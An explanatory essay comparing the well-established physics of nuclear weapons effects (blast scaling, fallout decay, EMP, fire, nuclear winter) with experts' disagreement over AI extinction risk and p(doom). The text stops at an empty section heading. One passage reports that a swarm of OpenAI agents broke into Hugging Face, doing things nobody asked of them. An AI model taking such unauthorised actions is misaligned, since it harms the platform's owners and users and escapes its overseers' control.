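# Scientific Consensus on Nuclear Weapons Effects and Expert Disagreement over AI Danger

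## What is being compared when AI is set beside nuclear weapons?

Lists of dangers to humanity now include both nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but scientists know far more about the effects of nuclear weapons. A physicist who knows the height at which a one-megaton bomb (one that releases as much energy as a million tons of TNT) will explode, and has a map of the city below, can calculate how far out the blast will bring down houses and the heat will burn skin. Nobody has a formula for calculating the effects of an AI system more capable than people, and researchers who have spent their careers on the technology give estimates of the chance of catastrophe that range from about zero to almost certain.

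Many writers on AI policy cite expert agreement about nuclear weapons and disagreement about AI danger as one reason nuclear controls will not carry over to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them contrast the lack of international consensus on AI risk with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, and call this a key difference. If consensus came before controls in the nuclear case, governments may have to wait until AI experts agree on how dangerous the technology is, or until a disaster makes the danger clear. That conclusion depends on what the nuclear experts agreed about, and much of the contrast disappears when experts in the two fields are compared on the same kinds of questions.

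### Effect, probability and action

Someone who asks how dangerous a thing is may want to know what would happen if some event occurred (the event's conditional effect), how likely the event is, or what action is justified now. The answer to the third question depends on the effect and the probability together, as well as on the burdens the action would impose and who would bear them.

In a hypothetical case, physicists agree that a certain bomb, exploded over the centre of a certain city, would kill 300,000 people. One analyst puts the chance of such an attack at 1 in 100 each year, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Multiplying deaths by probability gives an expected loss of 3,000 deaths a year on the higher estimate (300,000 × 1/100) and 30 on the lower (300,000 × 1/10,000). The results differ a hundredfold even though both use the same physics. A treaty that halved the chance of attack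 would save an expected 1,500 lives a year on the higher estimate and 15 on the lower. The city's government could not tell from blast calculations alone whether that benefit was worth giving up its own missiles.

Weapons physics supplies the 300,000 and nothing else in this example. It does so for one explosion, moreover, and a war is many explosions plus whatever they set off. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, called both the consequences and the likelihood of nuclear war "highly uncertain". He counted blast, radiation and fallout (the radioactive particles that return to the ground) among the better-understood effects, but warned that nuclear winter, a global cooling caused by soot from burning cities, might kill more people than all of these. Scientists remain divided about that cooling, as Ross (2025) reported in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

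The number people usually quote for AI differs because it combines effect and probability in one figure. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Two forecasters could both answer 10% for different reasons. One might give companies only a 10% chance of ever building an AI far beyond human ability, but think that such a system would almost certainly destroy humanity. The other might be sure that companies will build it and think it has a 10% chance of destroying humanity. They would disagree about both how likely such an AI is and how dangerous it would be, which a government would want to know. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the figure into four component probabilities for calculation, but only rough guesses are available for their values.

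The word "doom" also covers outcomes of different severity. Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Many experts also give no time frame, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists among the reasons estimates are hard to compare. So one person's p(doom) of 20% may describe a milder event, over a longer period, than another's 5%.

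The fair nuclear counterpart to p(doom) is the probability of a nuclear war that ruins civilization, and physicists have no formula for that. The AI researcher Yann LeCun was comparing two unsettled probabilities when he called an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", in a remark quoted by Axios. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts his own p(doom) at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

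Nuclear scientists are still better placed than AI experts to say what would happen if the event they warn about occurred, at least for single explosions. A physicist can specify a nuclear explosion in advance by its energy, height and place, while nobody has specified the AI event in that way. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, made a related point about materials in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The physics of the bomb lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities, say mostly in advance how much enriched uranium or plutonium is a "significant" quantity. It is much harder to say how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous, because data, training methods and system design matter too.

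### The argument over the analogy

The best-known sentence linking the two dangers is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. Several hundred scientists and public figures signed it, declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing laureate Yoshua Bengio, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his models of nuclear winter.

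The sentence calls for action but gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, which is partly why so many people could sign it. The Center went further in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that the signatories had not made. In the body of the release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, returned to the call for action, saying that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort.

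Most people who have drawn the comparison since have also wanted action. In September 2026 Bengio called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, in an interview The Korea Times published as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A candidate for UN secretary-general made a similar call the same week, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio conceded that the future was "uncertain and debated" and based his case on severity, which he called "extraordinary". Accepting that argument doesn't require accepting any particular p(doom), but it does require thinking the probability is more than negligible.

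Others discuss AI and nuclear weapons together because they expect the two to interact. More than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons on 16 July 2026, as Diaz-Maurin (2026) reported in *AI for peace*, out of concern that the combination is eroding human control over decisions about survival. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which published his report, also sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close the world is to global catastrophe. Its board's *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) listed nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and the "potential threat" of AI, using "potential" only for AI.

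Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, then at the London institute Chatham House, rejected the parallel within a month of the 2023 statement. They argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that nuclear weapons had posed a "known, quantifiable existential risk" from early on, whereas there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI. Their nuclear claim is overstated. They cited calculations that fewer than 100 weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation, but a hundred blasts would leave most of the world's land untouched, so any such figure must depend on the disputed climate effects. Scouras held that people who call nuclear war an existential risk do so "carelessly".

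Their remark about AI is also partly out of date. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that take actions on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The breach is hard evidence that such systems can do serious things nobody asked them to do, but not that they can cause human extinction. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarized it, found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

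Afina and Lewis made a stronger argument about control. Bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that inspectors can find, whereas AI is software that anyone can copy. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) developed this argument further in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argued that AI has uses across the whole economy, that it has no input as easy to withhold as uranium, and that its military value grows by degrees, while a state either has the bomb or does not. They added that the nuclear regime had relied on "a unique global consensus on nuclear dangers", which they attributed to the specific and destructive use of the weapon, so in their account the destruction of two cities persuaded the world more than any calculation did.

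None of this bears on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Horowitz and Kahn could be right about uranium while Bengio is right about severity. The public dispute over chips shows the same confusion more crudely. When the United States moved to let Nvidia sell advanced processors to China, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the comparison "lunacy" and "a lousy analogy" in remarks carried by NDTV. Amodei was talking about who should have a powerful technology, and someone could agree with either man while holding almost any view about extinction.

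Other critics keep the analogy but change which nuclear effect AI is compared with. In *Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 essay in the Bulletin, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack complained that people who equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear strike repeat the all-or-nothing thinking of the early Cold War. They proposed nuclear winter as a better model, since its disruption spreads through global systems in uncertain and complicated ways. Their examples, already under way, were AI-written disinformation, the polarizing effect of social media algorithms and the flood of synthetic media. These are very different from famine under a darkened sky, and the resemblance is looser than the essay's title suggests. But the choice of model is revealing, because nuclear winter is the part of the subject on which nuclear scientists themselves disagree.

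More than 60 specialists discussed much of this at a Federation of American Scientists meeting in Washington in February 2026. They described the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons use as "certain and comparatively well-understood" and those of AI as "uncertain, dynamic". The first description covers what happens once someone fires the weapons, which is fairly clear. But the probability of nuclear war depends on whether deterrence works and whether anyone could control an escalating war, and Panda reminded the meeting that scholars have argued over both questions for decades.

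### Consensus, and who counts as an expert

Scientific consensus means broad, though not necessarily unanimous, agreement among qualified people on a defined question, for shared reasons. There is such a consensus on the blast from a single bomb, since the specialists know what they are calculating and can check one another's answers against measurements from past tests. The 2023 statement on AI has eminent signatories, but it is better described as a coalition than a consensus, because its single sentence does not define an event and two people may have signed it with quite different catastrophes in mind.

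Debates about AI often lack a defined question. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026), the phrase "AI safety" has at least four meanings in different communities, so people at summits and in legislatures talk past one another. A vote among experts on whether AI is "safe" would be of little use until they agreed on which of the four meanings to apply.

People also disagree about who counts as qualified. One candidate group is the researchers who build AI systems. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which many highly skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and those who knew least about them were also the least worried. Learning about AI safety may make researchers worry more, but the survey fits equally well with the explanation that researchers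 who are already worried are more likely to read the safety literature. If so, a panel made up only of safety specialists would be biased towards alarm, but a panel of machine-learning researchers at large would include many who have never studied the question.

Some critics would consult a wider range of experts, or distrust the most prominent ones. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel*, a Norwegian news report of September 2026, contrasted the warnings of Hinton, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell with the views of Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington. Bender regards the catastrophe scenarios as baseless and accuses AI companies of using them to divert attention from harm they already cause. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, suspected another motive, since new rules would slow down everyone behind the leading American companies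 and so keep those companies in front. These suspicions apply less easily to Bengio, a university professor who runs a non-profit, than to a chief executive. They do not show that any estimate is wrong, but they do explain why a government that dislikes one set of experts can always find another.

### Shock and agreement

A shock is a sudden event that puts a danger on leaders' agendas. It can be a disaster, a near miss or the unveiling of a new capability. Hiroshima was almost impossible to overlook. The Hugging Face breach was a smaller shock. By mid-September AI was expected to dominate the annual gathering of leaders at the UN, but the breach was not the only cause, since workers at leading AI companies had resigned with public warnings in the same period.

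The warnings drew attention but did not lead to agreement. President Trump dismissed them as "hoaxes" on 14 September, The Korea Times reported. Two days later, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the largest AI laboratories to talks on the pace of development.

Panda doubts that AI will have a "Hiroshima moment." He suggested in his paper for the Federation of American Scientists that it may spread as electricity and aviation did, with effects that build up over years. He used the first Soviet nuclear test to show that even a sudden event can leave room for doubt. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the test in 1949, but analysts disagreed about whether the source was a weapon, and President Truman appeared unconvinced long afterward that the Soviets had the bomb.

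An agreement is a commitment between governments to limit, disclose or give up something, whether in a binding treaty or a looser political text. The Rome Declaration is not an agreement in this sense, because its signatories don't command armies or regulate companies. The parties to an agreement need not share an estimate of the danger, but each must prefer the agreement to having none. In the invented city, the analyst who expects 3,000 deaths a year and the colleague who expects 30 could both support the treaty if it required small enough sacrifices, but they would come to disagree about it as the sacrifices grew.

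## How precisely can the effects of a nuclear explosion be predicted?

The 300,000 deaths in the invented city were an assumption. A physicist who wanted a real estimate would start from the bomb's yield (its energy in tons of TNT) and work out how far each effect reaches. The standard public source is a US government handbook first published in 1950. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977) revised it with results from the last American atmospheric tests. Its curves let a reader predict fairly well how far away a blast will wreck a house. It is much harder to predict where fallout will land or how many people will die.

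### Blast, heat and radiation

Nuclear bombs get their energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei (fission), or from both fission and joining light nuclei (fusion). When a fission bomb explodes in the air below about 40,000 feet, roughly 50% of its energy goes into blast and 35% into heat and light. Another 5% leaves as nuclear radiation within about a minute, and the last 10% is released slowly as the radioactive debris decays. A typical hydrogen bomb gets about half its energy from fusion, which lowers the share released by decaying debris to about 5%. TNT heats up to only a few thousand degrees, compared with tens of millions in a nuclear explosion, so almost all its energy goes into blast. A 20-kiloton fission bomb therefore produces only about as much blast as 10 kilotons of TNT.

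The blast is a front of compressed air moving outward with a strong wind behind it. Engineers measure its strength by overpressure, the pressure above that of the surrounding air, usually in pounds per square inch (psi). Ordinary air pressure at sea level is 14.7 psi. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists the damage at different overpressures. At 1 psi, flying glass and debris endanger people. At 5 psi, the blast pushes on the wall of a typical two-storey house with a force of more than 180 tons, the wind blows at 160 miles per hour, and the house collapses. At 20 psi, reinforced concrete buildings collapse too. A human body can withstand up to 30 psi, so most blast deaths happen when a building falls on someone or the wind throws them against something.

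Heat from the fireball arrives before the blast. On a fairly clear day, a one-megaton air burst can cause moderately severe burns on bare skin 12 miles away, about as far as the 1 psi blast reaches. The number of burns depends heavily on the weather and on how many people are outdoors, since clothing and walls stop most of the heat. According to Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2015), in *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, American planners in 1945 expected blast to do most of the harm in Japan, but postwar investigators attributed the majority of an estimated 200,000 casualties to burns. The heat also starts fires, whose spread is harder to predict.

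The radiation emitted in the first minute consists mainly of gamma rays and neutrons, which pass through ordinary walls. About four feet of concrete would probably protect people from it a mile from a one-megaton air burst, but the blast there would destroy any building not specially designed to resist it. The initial radiation from a weapon of that size therefore mostly reaches people whom the blast would kill anyway. Blast, heat and initial radiation make up the prompt effects. Residual radiation can injure people much farther away than the prompt effects can, because the wind carries the fallout.

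### Scaling from one bomb to another

Nobody has to test a bomb of every size to know how far its blast will reach. The distance at which a given overpressure occurs grows as the cube root of the yield:

D = D₁ × W^(1/3)

Here W is the yield in kilotons, D₁ is the distance for a one-kiloton explosion, and D is the distance for the larger one. The cube root appears because the blast's energy spreads through a volume of air, and the volume of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius. Eight times the energy can therefore produce the same pressure twice as far away. Full-scale tests confirmed the law up to the megaton range, and Glasstone and Dolan wrote that engineers could apply it "with confidence".

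On their one-kiloton curves, an overpressure of 4 psi, enough to damage a typical house severely, reaches farthest when the bomb explodes at about 1,100 feet. It then extends 2,600 feet from ground zero, the point directly below the explosion. A lower burst puts more pressure on the ground directly underneath but less farther out. The best height also grows with the cube root of the yield, so a 125-kiloton bomb must explode at 5,500 feet to spread 4 psi as far as possible.

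| Yield | Distance compared with 1 kiloton | Distance to 4 psi | Area inside that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 1 | 2,600 feet (0.5 miles) | 0.8 square miles |
| 15 kilotons (about Hiroshima) | 2.5 | 6,400 feet (1.2 miles) | 4.6 square miles |
| 125 kilotons | 5 | 13,000 feet (2.5 miles) | 19 square miles |
| 1 megaton | 10 | 26,000 feet (4.9 miles) | 76 square miles |

The damaged area grows as the square of the distance, so a thousand times the energy damages only about a hundred times the area. Ten 100-kiloton bombs would damage roughly twice as much ground as one one-megaton bomb, provided their damaged areas did not overlap. The one-megaton row is a little rough because the simple law assumes air of sea-level density and needs corrections for bursts much above 5,000 feet. It still fits the Office of Technology Assessment's figures of 5 psi at 4.4 miles and 3 psi at 5.9 miles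 for a one-megaton burst at 8,000 feet.

Part of the blast calculation comes straight from the laws of physics. Mass, momentum and energy are all conserved as air passes through the front of the blast, and from this an engineer can derive the speed of the wind just behind it:

u = (5p / 7P) × c / √(1 + 6p / 7P)

In this equation, p is the overpressure, P is the ordinary air pressure and c is the speed of sound. For an overpressure of 5 psi at sea level, it gives a wind speed of 239 feet per second, or 163 miles per hour, very close to the 160 miles per hour in the congressional report. The same reasoning shows that a wall facing the blast head-on is briefly exposed to more than twice the wave's overpressure, about 11 psi for a 5 psi wave.

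As Glasstone and Dolan note, all of this holds for nearly ideal conditions. But if the ground's surface absorbs heat well, the flash creates a layer of hot air above it before the blast arrives. Part of the blast then runs ahead through this layer, raising dust, and the sudden jump in pressure assumed in the equations becomes a slow rise or disappears. Near the ground, this can considerably change the forces on a building.

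### From damage to deaths

Deaths are harder to predict than overpressures. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, people standing in a typical house have a 50% chance of dying at 3.5 psi, while people lying down when the blast arrives have the same chance at 7 psi. Because the effects also vary from building to building, the Office called it "impossible to calculate with any precision" how many people a given blast would kill.

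Some analysts get round this by assuming that as many people survive inside the 5 psi circle as die outside it, which makes the death toll equal to the number of people inside the circle. The Office instead assumed an average lethal overpressure of 5 to 6 psi for people at home, which means that more than half of those whose houses collapse on them survive. Two analysts could therefore agree on every overpressure in the invented city and still calculate different death tolls.

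### Fallout: when it fades and where it lands

Time is the easier half of the fallout problem. Fresh fallout contains more than 300 isotopes (variants of an element) of 36 elements, and each radioactive one decays at its own rate. Their combined radiation nevertheless follows a fairly simple rule:

R(t) = R(1) × t^(−1.2)

R(t) is the dose rate t hours after the explosion and R(1) is the rate at one hour. Physicists measure the dose in rads, a unit of the radiation energy that the body absorbs. In practice people remember that for every sevenfold increase in time, the dose rate falls about tenfold. If a patch of ground gives off 1,000 rads per hour at one hour, the two versions compare as follows:

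| Time after the explosion | Sevenfold rule (rads per hour) | Formula (rads per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 7 hours | 100 | 97 |
| 49 hours (2 days) | 10 | 9.4 |
| 343 hours (2 weeks) | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2,401 hours (14 weeks) | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The sevenfold rule is accurate to within about 25% for the first two weeks and to within a factor of two for about six months. After that, radiation falls faster than the rule predicts. People without shelter are exposed to the most radiation in the early hours. If fallout reaches a town six hours after the explosion, a person who stays outside for five days will receive more than half of the total dose on the first day.

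The exponent of 1.2 is an average. Fallout measured after actual tests has decayed with exponents from 0.9 to 2.0, and the exponent has sometimes changed over time after the same explosion. After two days, the ground in the table would still give off 30 rads per hour with an exponent of 0.9, but only 0.4 with an exponent of 2.0. Rain can also wash the particles into the soil, and a second explosion can add new ones. Glasstone and Dolan therefore advised anyone in a real emergency to check the estimates with instruments as often as possible.

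Where the fallout will land is harder to predict. Whether there is much local fallout depends largely on the height of the burst. The fireball of a one-megaton bomb grows to about 5,700 feet across, so it does not touch the ground if the bomb explodes more than 2,850 feet up. The radioactive debris then condenses into tiny particles that drift for a long time, and little of it comes down nearby unless rain or snow catches it. In a ground burst, the debris sticks to soil sucked up by the explosion, and about 40% to 70% of the radioactivity returns to earth within a day. An attacker would choose a ground burst to destroy something small and hard, such as a missile silo, and an air burst to flatten factories, so the fallout depends on a military decision that people downwind could not know in advance.

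Fallout also depends on the wind, which can blow in different directions at different heights. A grain falling from 60,000 feet passes through all of these winds, and its size determines how long it spends in each. Grains less than about 30 micrometres in radius are still in the air after 20 hours, by which time a 15-mile-per-hour wind has carried them 300 miles. Planners simplify by using one average wind, which produces a neat, cigar-shaped fallout pattern. Under this simplification, with a 15-mile-per-hour wind, someone in the open 20 miles downwind of a two-megaton ground burst that gets half its energy from fission would receive about 2,000 rads within 18 hours. Someone 100 miles downwind would receive about 80.

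Real fallout patterns are much more irregular than the simplified ones. In May 1957 American scientists exploded a 12-kiloton device called Boltzmann on a tower in Nevada, and found a spot about 60 miles beyond the edge of the test site that was seven times more radioactive than the land around it. The spot was directly downwind of a mountain range, and observers had reported rain nearby, either of which could have caused the higher reading. Glasstone and Dolan thought the simplified patterns were good enough for estimating the overall effect of a large attack, since errors in one place would partly offset errors in another, but they did not say the same about predicting fallout in a particular town.

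The worst American case was the Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, a 15-megaton explosion seven feet above a coral reef. Its fallout contaminated more than 7,000 square miles so heavily that people there would have had to leave or take shelter to avoid death or radiation injury. The northwestern tip of Rongelap Atoll, 100 miles from the explosion, received 3,300 rads over the first four days, while an inhabited part of the atoll about 25 miles farther south received 220. A dose of 700 rads over that period would probably kill the great majority of people exposed to it, so the dose fell from lethal to survivable within about 25 miles. The islanders received up to 175 rads before they were evacuated. Even after the test, scientists had too few measurements from the open ocean to map the fallout reliably, and Glasstone and Dolan called the choice of pattern "largely a matter of guesswork".

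### Where the knowledge came from

Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in New Mexico in July 1945, scientists' forecasts of its yield ranged from zero to 45 kilotons. It took years for them to settle on 21. Estimates for the Hiroshima bomb ranged from 6 to 23 kilotons before converging on about 15, as Frankel and colleagues recounted, and some specialists still dispute the figure. Under the cube-root law, errors in yield cause smaller errors in the predicted reach of the blast. A 23-kiloton bomb has almost four times the energy of a 6-kiloton one, but its blast reaches less than 1.6 times as far. A 20% error in yield causes an error of only about 6% in distance.

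Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear bombs did to real cities, but nobody had set up instruments there as they would for an experiment. The destruction of hospitals and population records left even the number of casualties uncertain. Most knowledge of weapons effects came later. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the last in 1992, and devoted about a tenth of them to studying these effects. The rest were mainly for developing new warheads and checking that existing ones were safe and would work.

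By the early 1960s, people could estimate the effects of a nuclear explosion with a slide rule. *Nuclear Bomb Effects Computer* (Fletcher, Albright and colleagues, 1963) described a circular one, on sale to the public, that gave 28 effects for yields from one kiloton to 20 megatons. For example, it gave a heat of 24 calories per square centimetre for a yield of 100 kilotons at a distance of 1.6 miles. The designers had fitted equations to the curves in the 1962 edition of the government handbook. They presented the answers as the best available approximations for open ground, and warned that weather, terrain, weapon design and burst conditions would all introduce errors.

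Publishing the handbook also let foreign governments check it. The Soviet Union had been testing bombs since 1949, and its scientists could compare the American curves with their own measurements. The Soviet Defence Ministry's publishing house brought out a Russian translation of the 1957 edition in 1960, according to the online catalogue LinguaHiroshima. The ministry presumably would not have printed a handbook that its specialists knew to be badly wrong. But later Soviet agreement with the handbook is weaker evidence of its accuracy, because Soviet writers may have copied from the translation. *Civil Defense*, a 1970 Soviet textbook available in American translation (Egorov, Shlyakhov and Alabin, 1973), heads its chapter on weapons "according to data of the foreign press".

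Better evidence comes from the CIA's *Chapter V of Secret Soviet Manual on Atomic Weapons and Antiatome Protection* (1962), a translation of part of a manual that the Soviet Defence Ministry had issued in 1957 for its own use. The chapter covers the initial radiation only. Its authors calculated that gamma rays from the fission debris of a 30-kiloton bomb carry about 4% of the energy released, which is consistent with the American figure of 5% for all initial radiation, neutrons included. They also gave a formula for the dose of gamma rays at a distance of R metres:

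Dose = (k / R²) × e^(−R/250)

The number k depends on the yield and on whether the bomb explodes in the air or on the ground. Dividing by R² accounts for the rays spreading out, and the exponential term accounts for the air absorbing them. Together they make the dose fall steeply with distance. For a 30-kiloton air burst, the manual lists 2,250 roentgens (a unit close to the rad for this purpose) at 1,000 metres and 75 at 1,600 metres.

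The Soviet manual cited experimental results for the neutrons, which suggests that it drew on Soviet test data. Its writers could also have read the American handbook of 1950, so their work may not have been fully independent. The chapter covers radiation, so it is not evidence of whether the two sides agreed about blast. Still, the Soviet officers who used the manual had no foreign audience to impress and had good reason to want correct numbers.

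Military needs also determined which effects the Americans studied. War planners wanted to know how likely a weapon was to destroy a target, and blast suited that purpose because they could calculate it without knowing much about the target's contents or condition. Fire and the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics, were harder to quantify, so planners left them out of their damage estimates and scientists studied them less. According to Frankel and colleagues, all research on weapons effects accounted for less than half a percent of what the United States spent on its nuclear arsenal.

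More funding could not have removed every source of error. Glasstone and Dolan wrote in their preface that the figures "must inevitably include a substantial margin of error" because the results often depend on circumstances nobody could predict in an attack, and because two weapons of the same yield but different design can have markedly different effects. Almost four decades later, Frankel and colleagues considered blast and shock relatively well understood but still found "very large uncertainties" in the physical consequences of nuclear weapons as a whole.

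## Which effects of nuclear war do scientists still dispute?

Physicists can predict what one bomb would do in its first minute much better than what a war would do in its first year. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied the question since the 1980s, gave rough estimates of the deaths in the announcement of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions, approaching the population of the planet. Toon called the deaths from blast, burns and initial radiation "relatively easy to compute" and those from environmental change "difficult to predict". On his upper figures, the effects that are hard to predict would cause about nine in ten deaths.

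### Effects that nobody expected

Even single explosions have surprised the people who set them off. Frankel and colleagues recounted that American planners in 1945 foresaw neither the firestorms in Japan nor the black rain, which carried radioactive soot and dust far from ground zero. In a firestorm, many fires burn together over a wide area, and the rising air draws in hurricane-strength winds from all sides. The Hiroshima firestorm lasted several hours and destroyed 4.5 square miles of the city. A year later, the US Navy exploded a bomb 90 feet under water at Bikini. The column of water it threw up collapsed into a radioactive mist that coated almost every ship in the test, and the Navy had no plans for cleaning them.

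On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton device called Starfish Prime 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Electrons from the bomb joined the Earth's natural radiation belts and stayed there into the early 1970s. Telstar 1, a pioneering television satellite, failed after a few months in orbit, and before long every other publicly known satellite had failed too.

The same test produced an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) that put out street lights in Honolulu, 800 nautical miles away. Gamma rays from a very high burst knock electrons out of air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field deflects them, generating a powerful electromagnetic field over a huge area. The pulse from a burst 500 kilometres above Omaha would reach all 48 contiguous American states. Physicists had a satisfactory explanation within a few years, but the 1963 test ban kept them from checking it with another explosion,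 and the United States had carried out only five high-altitude tests.

Experts are less sure what the pulse would do to a modern country. The American military exposed its own equipment to simulated pulses and recorded when it failed, but nobody made a comparable effort for civilian systems such as the power grid. A commission set up by Congress warned in 2009 that an attack could damage the grid for years and lead to many deaths. Frankel and colleagues found "wide uncertainty bands" around such forecasts. Modern circuits are much smaller than those of 1962 and easier to damage, so the Honolulu street lights are a poor guide to what a pulse would do today.

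Opinion about the threat to the ozone layer has changed more than once. In the 1970s scientists realized that nuclear fireballs produce nitrogen oxides, which destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1982 the writer Jonathan Schell drew on this to describe how nuclear war could cause human extinction. But researchers had already looked for ozone loss from the peak years of atmospheric testing and reported none, and others could detect no significant effect from large Soviet and Chinese tests. Official concern faded as arsenals shrank. A small group of researchers has since become concerned again, partly because smoke can destroy ozone too. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, lists both smoke and nitrogen oxides as causes of ozone loss. Estimates of the loss therefore depend partly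 on how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, which is also the main point in dispute about nuclear winter.

### Why planners left out fire

American planners left fires out of their damage estimates. The flash from a bomb ignites flammable material in its line of sight. The blast that follows blows out some of these fires but starts others by breaking gas lines and overturning stoves. The US military spent years trying to develop a tool to predict the outcome for a particular target, and judged every attempt a failure.

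Lynn Eden, a Stanford scholar of military organizations, thought planners were partly responsible for the difficulty of predicting fire damage. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), she traced the omission of fire from their calculations to the Second World War, when American air planners concentrated on destroying particular buildings with high explosive. Their successors inherited and improved methods for calculating blast damage, but had no such methods for fire and came to regard it as unpredictable.

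In 1986, the physicist Theodore Postol had offered a way to include it. In his model, a large bomb over a city lights so many fires that they merge into a mass fire, whose heat and fumes kill people who survived the blast. A one-megaton bomb can start fires well outside the circle in which houses collapse, so the deadly area contains many more people. Calculations in the same volume, *The Medical Implications of Nuclear War*, put deaths from one-megaton air bursts at 1.5 to 4 times the blast-based estimates when mass fire was included. If the 300,000 deaths in the invented city came from a blast calculation, mass fire would raise the figure to between 450,000 and 1.2 million.

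That range depends on the fires merging. Frankel and colleagues thought that modern city centres of concrete and steel might resist firestorms better than the wooden cities of 1945, though many cities in the developing world could still burn. They also argued that a planner who can't predict whether fire will destroy a particular factory may still be able to estimate roughly how much fire adds to the destruction across a whole attack. Including fire damage could even support a smaller arsenal, since each weapon would count as more destructive.

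### From burning cities to famine

For a fire to affect the climate, its soot has to reach the stratosphere, the stable layer of air above the weather. The amount that does so is roughly the product of five numbers:

S = A × F × b × e × h

Here A is the area that burns, F is the fuel on each square metre, b is the share of the fuel that burns, e is the soot from each tonne burned, and h is the share of the soot that rises high enough.

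None of the five is well known for a modern city. According to the National Academies, researchers have much poorer data on fuel in cities than in the countryside, and past urban fires may be a bad guide because building materials have changed. Nobody understands well how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. The amount of soot each tonne of fuel gives off is also highly uncertain, and Toon describes measurements of smoke from burning buildings as "non-existent".

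Errors in these numbers multiply. Suppose each number could plausibly be double or half its best guess. If all five were wrong in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of 32 (2⁵). If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be a factor of about 4.7 (2 to the power √5). A best guess of 5 million tonnes would then mean a range of about 1 million to 24 million tonnes.

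The height that soot reaches determines how long it lasts. Rain and settling remove it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere has no rain and little vertical mixing, and sunlight heats the black particles and lifts them further, so soot can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground.

Modellers agree more about what happens once smoke reaches the stratosphere. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reported that several climate groups had modelled about 5 million tonnes of smoke there and found similar effects. The latest such work comes from Britain. Its lead author, Ananth Ranjithkumar, said in the University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* that even a small regional war would affect the whole planet.

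Researchers use crop models to estimate how much of the harvest would be lost to cold, darkness and drought. In these models, 5 million tonnes of smoke reduces world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year, a larger loss than any natural variation on record. Robock and colleagues estimated that famine after such smaller wars could threaten 1 to 2 billion people. For a war between the United States and Russia, they assumed 150 million tonnes of smoke and calculated that about 6 billion people would starve.

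The last figure also depends on how people behave. The calculation assumes that international trade stops, that nobody wastes food, and that people eat half of all livestock in the first year and most of the crops that would have fed the other half. It then allots each country's food to as many people as that food can keep active and counts everyone else as starving. Robock and colleagues think their models probably understate the harm, because they leave out fallout, ultraviolet light and the loss of fertilizer, transport and social order. They may be right for a given amount of smoke, but the 150 million tonnes is an input to the calculation, subject to all the uncertainty about fires and soot.

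### Where the rival groups part

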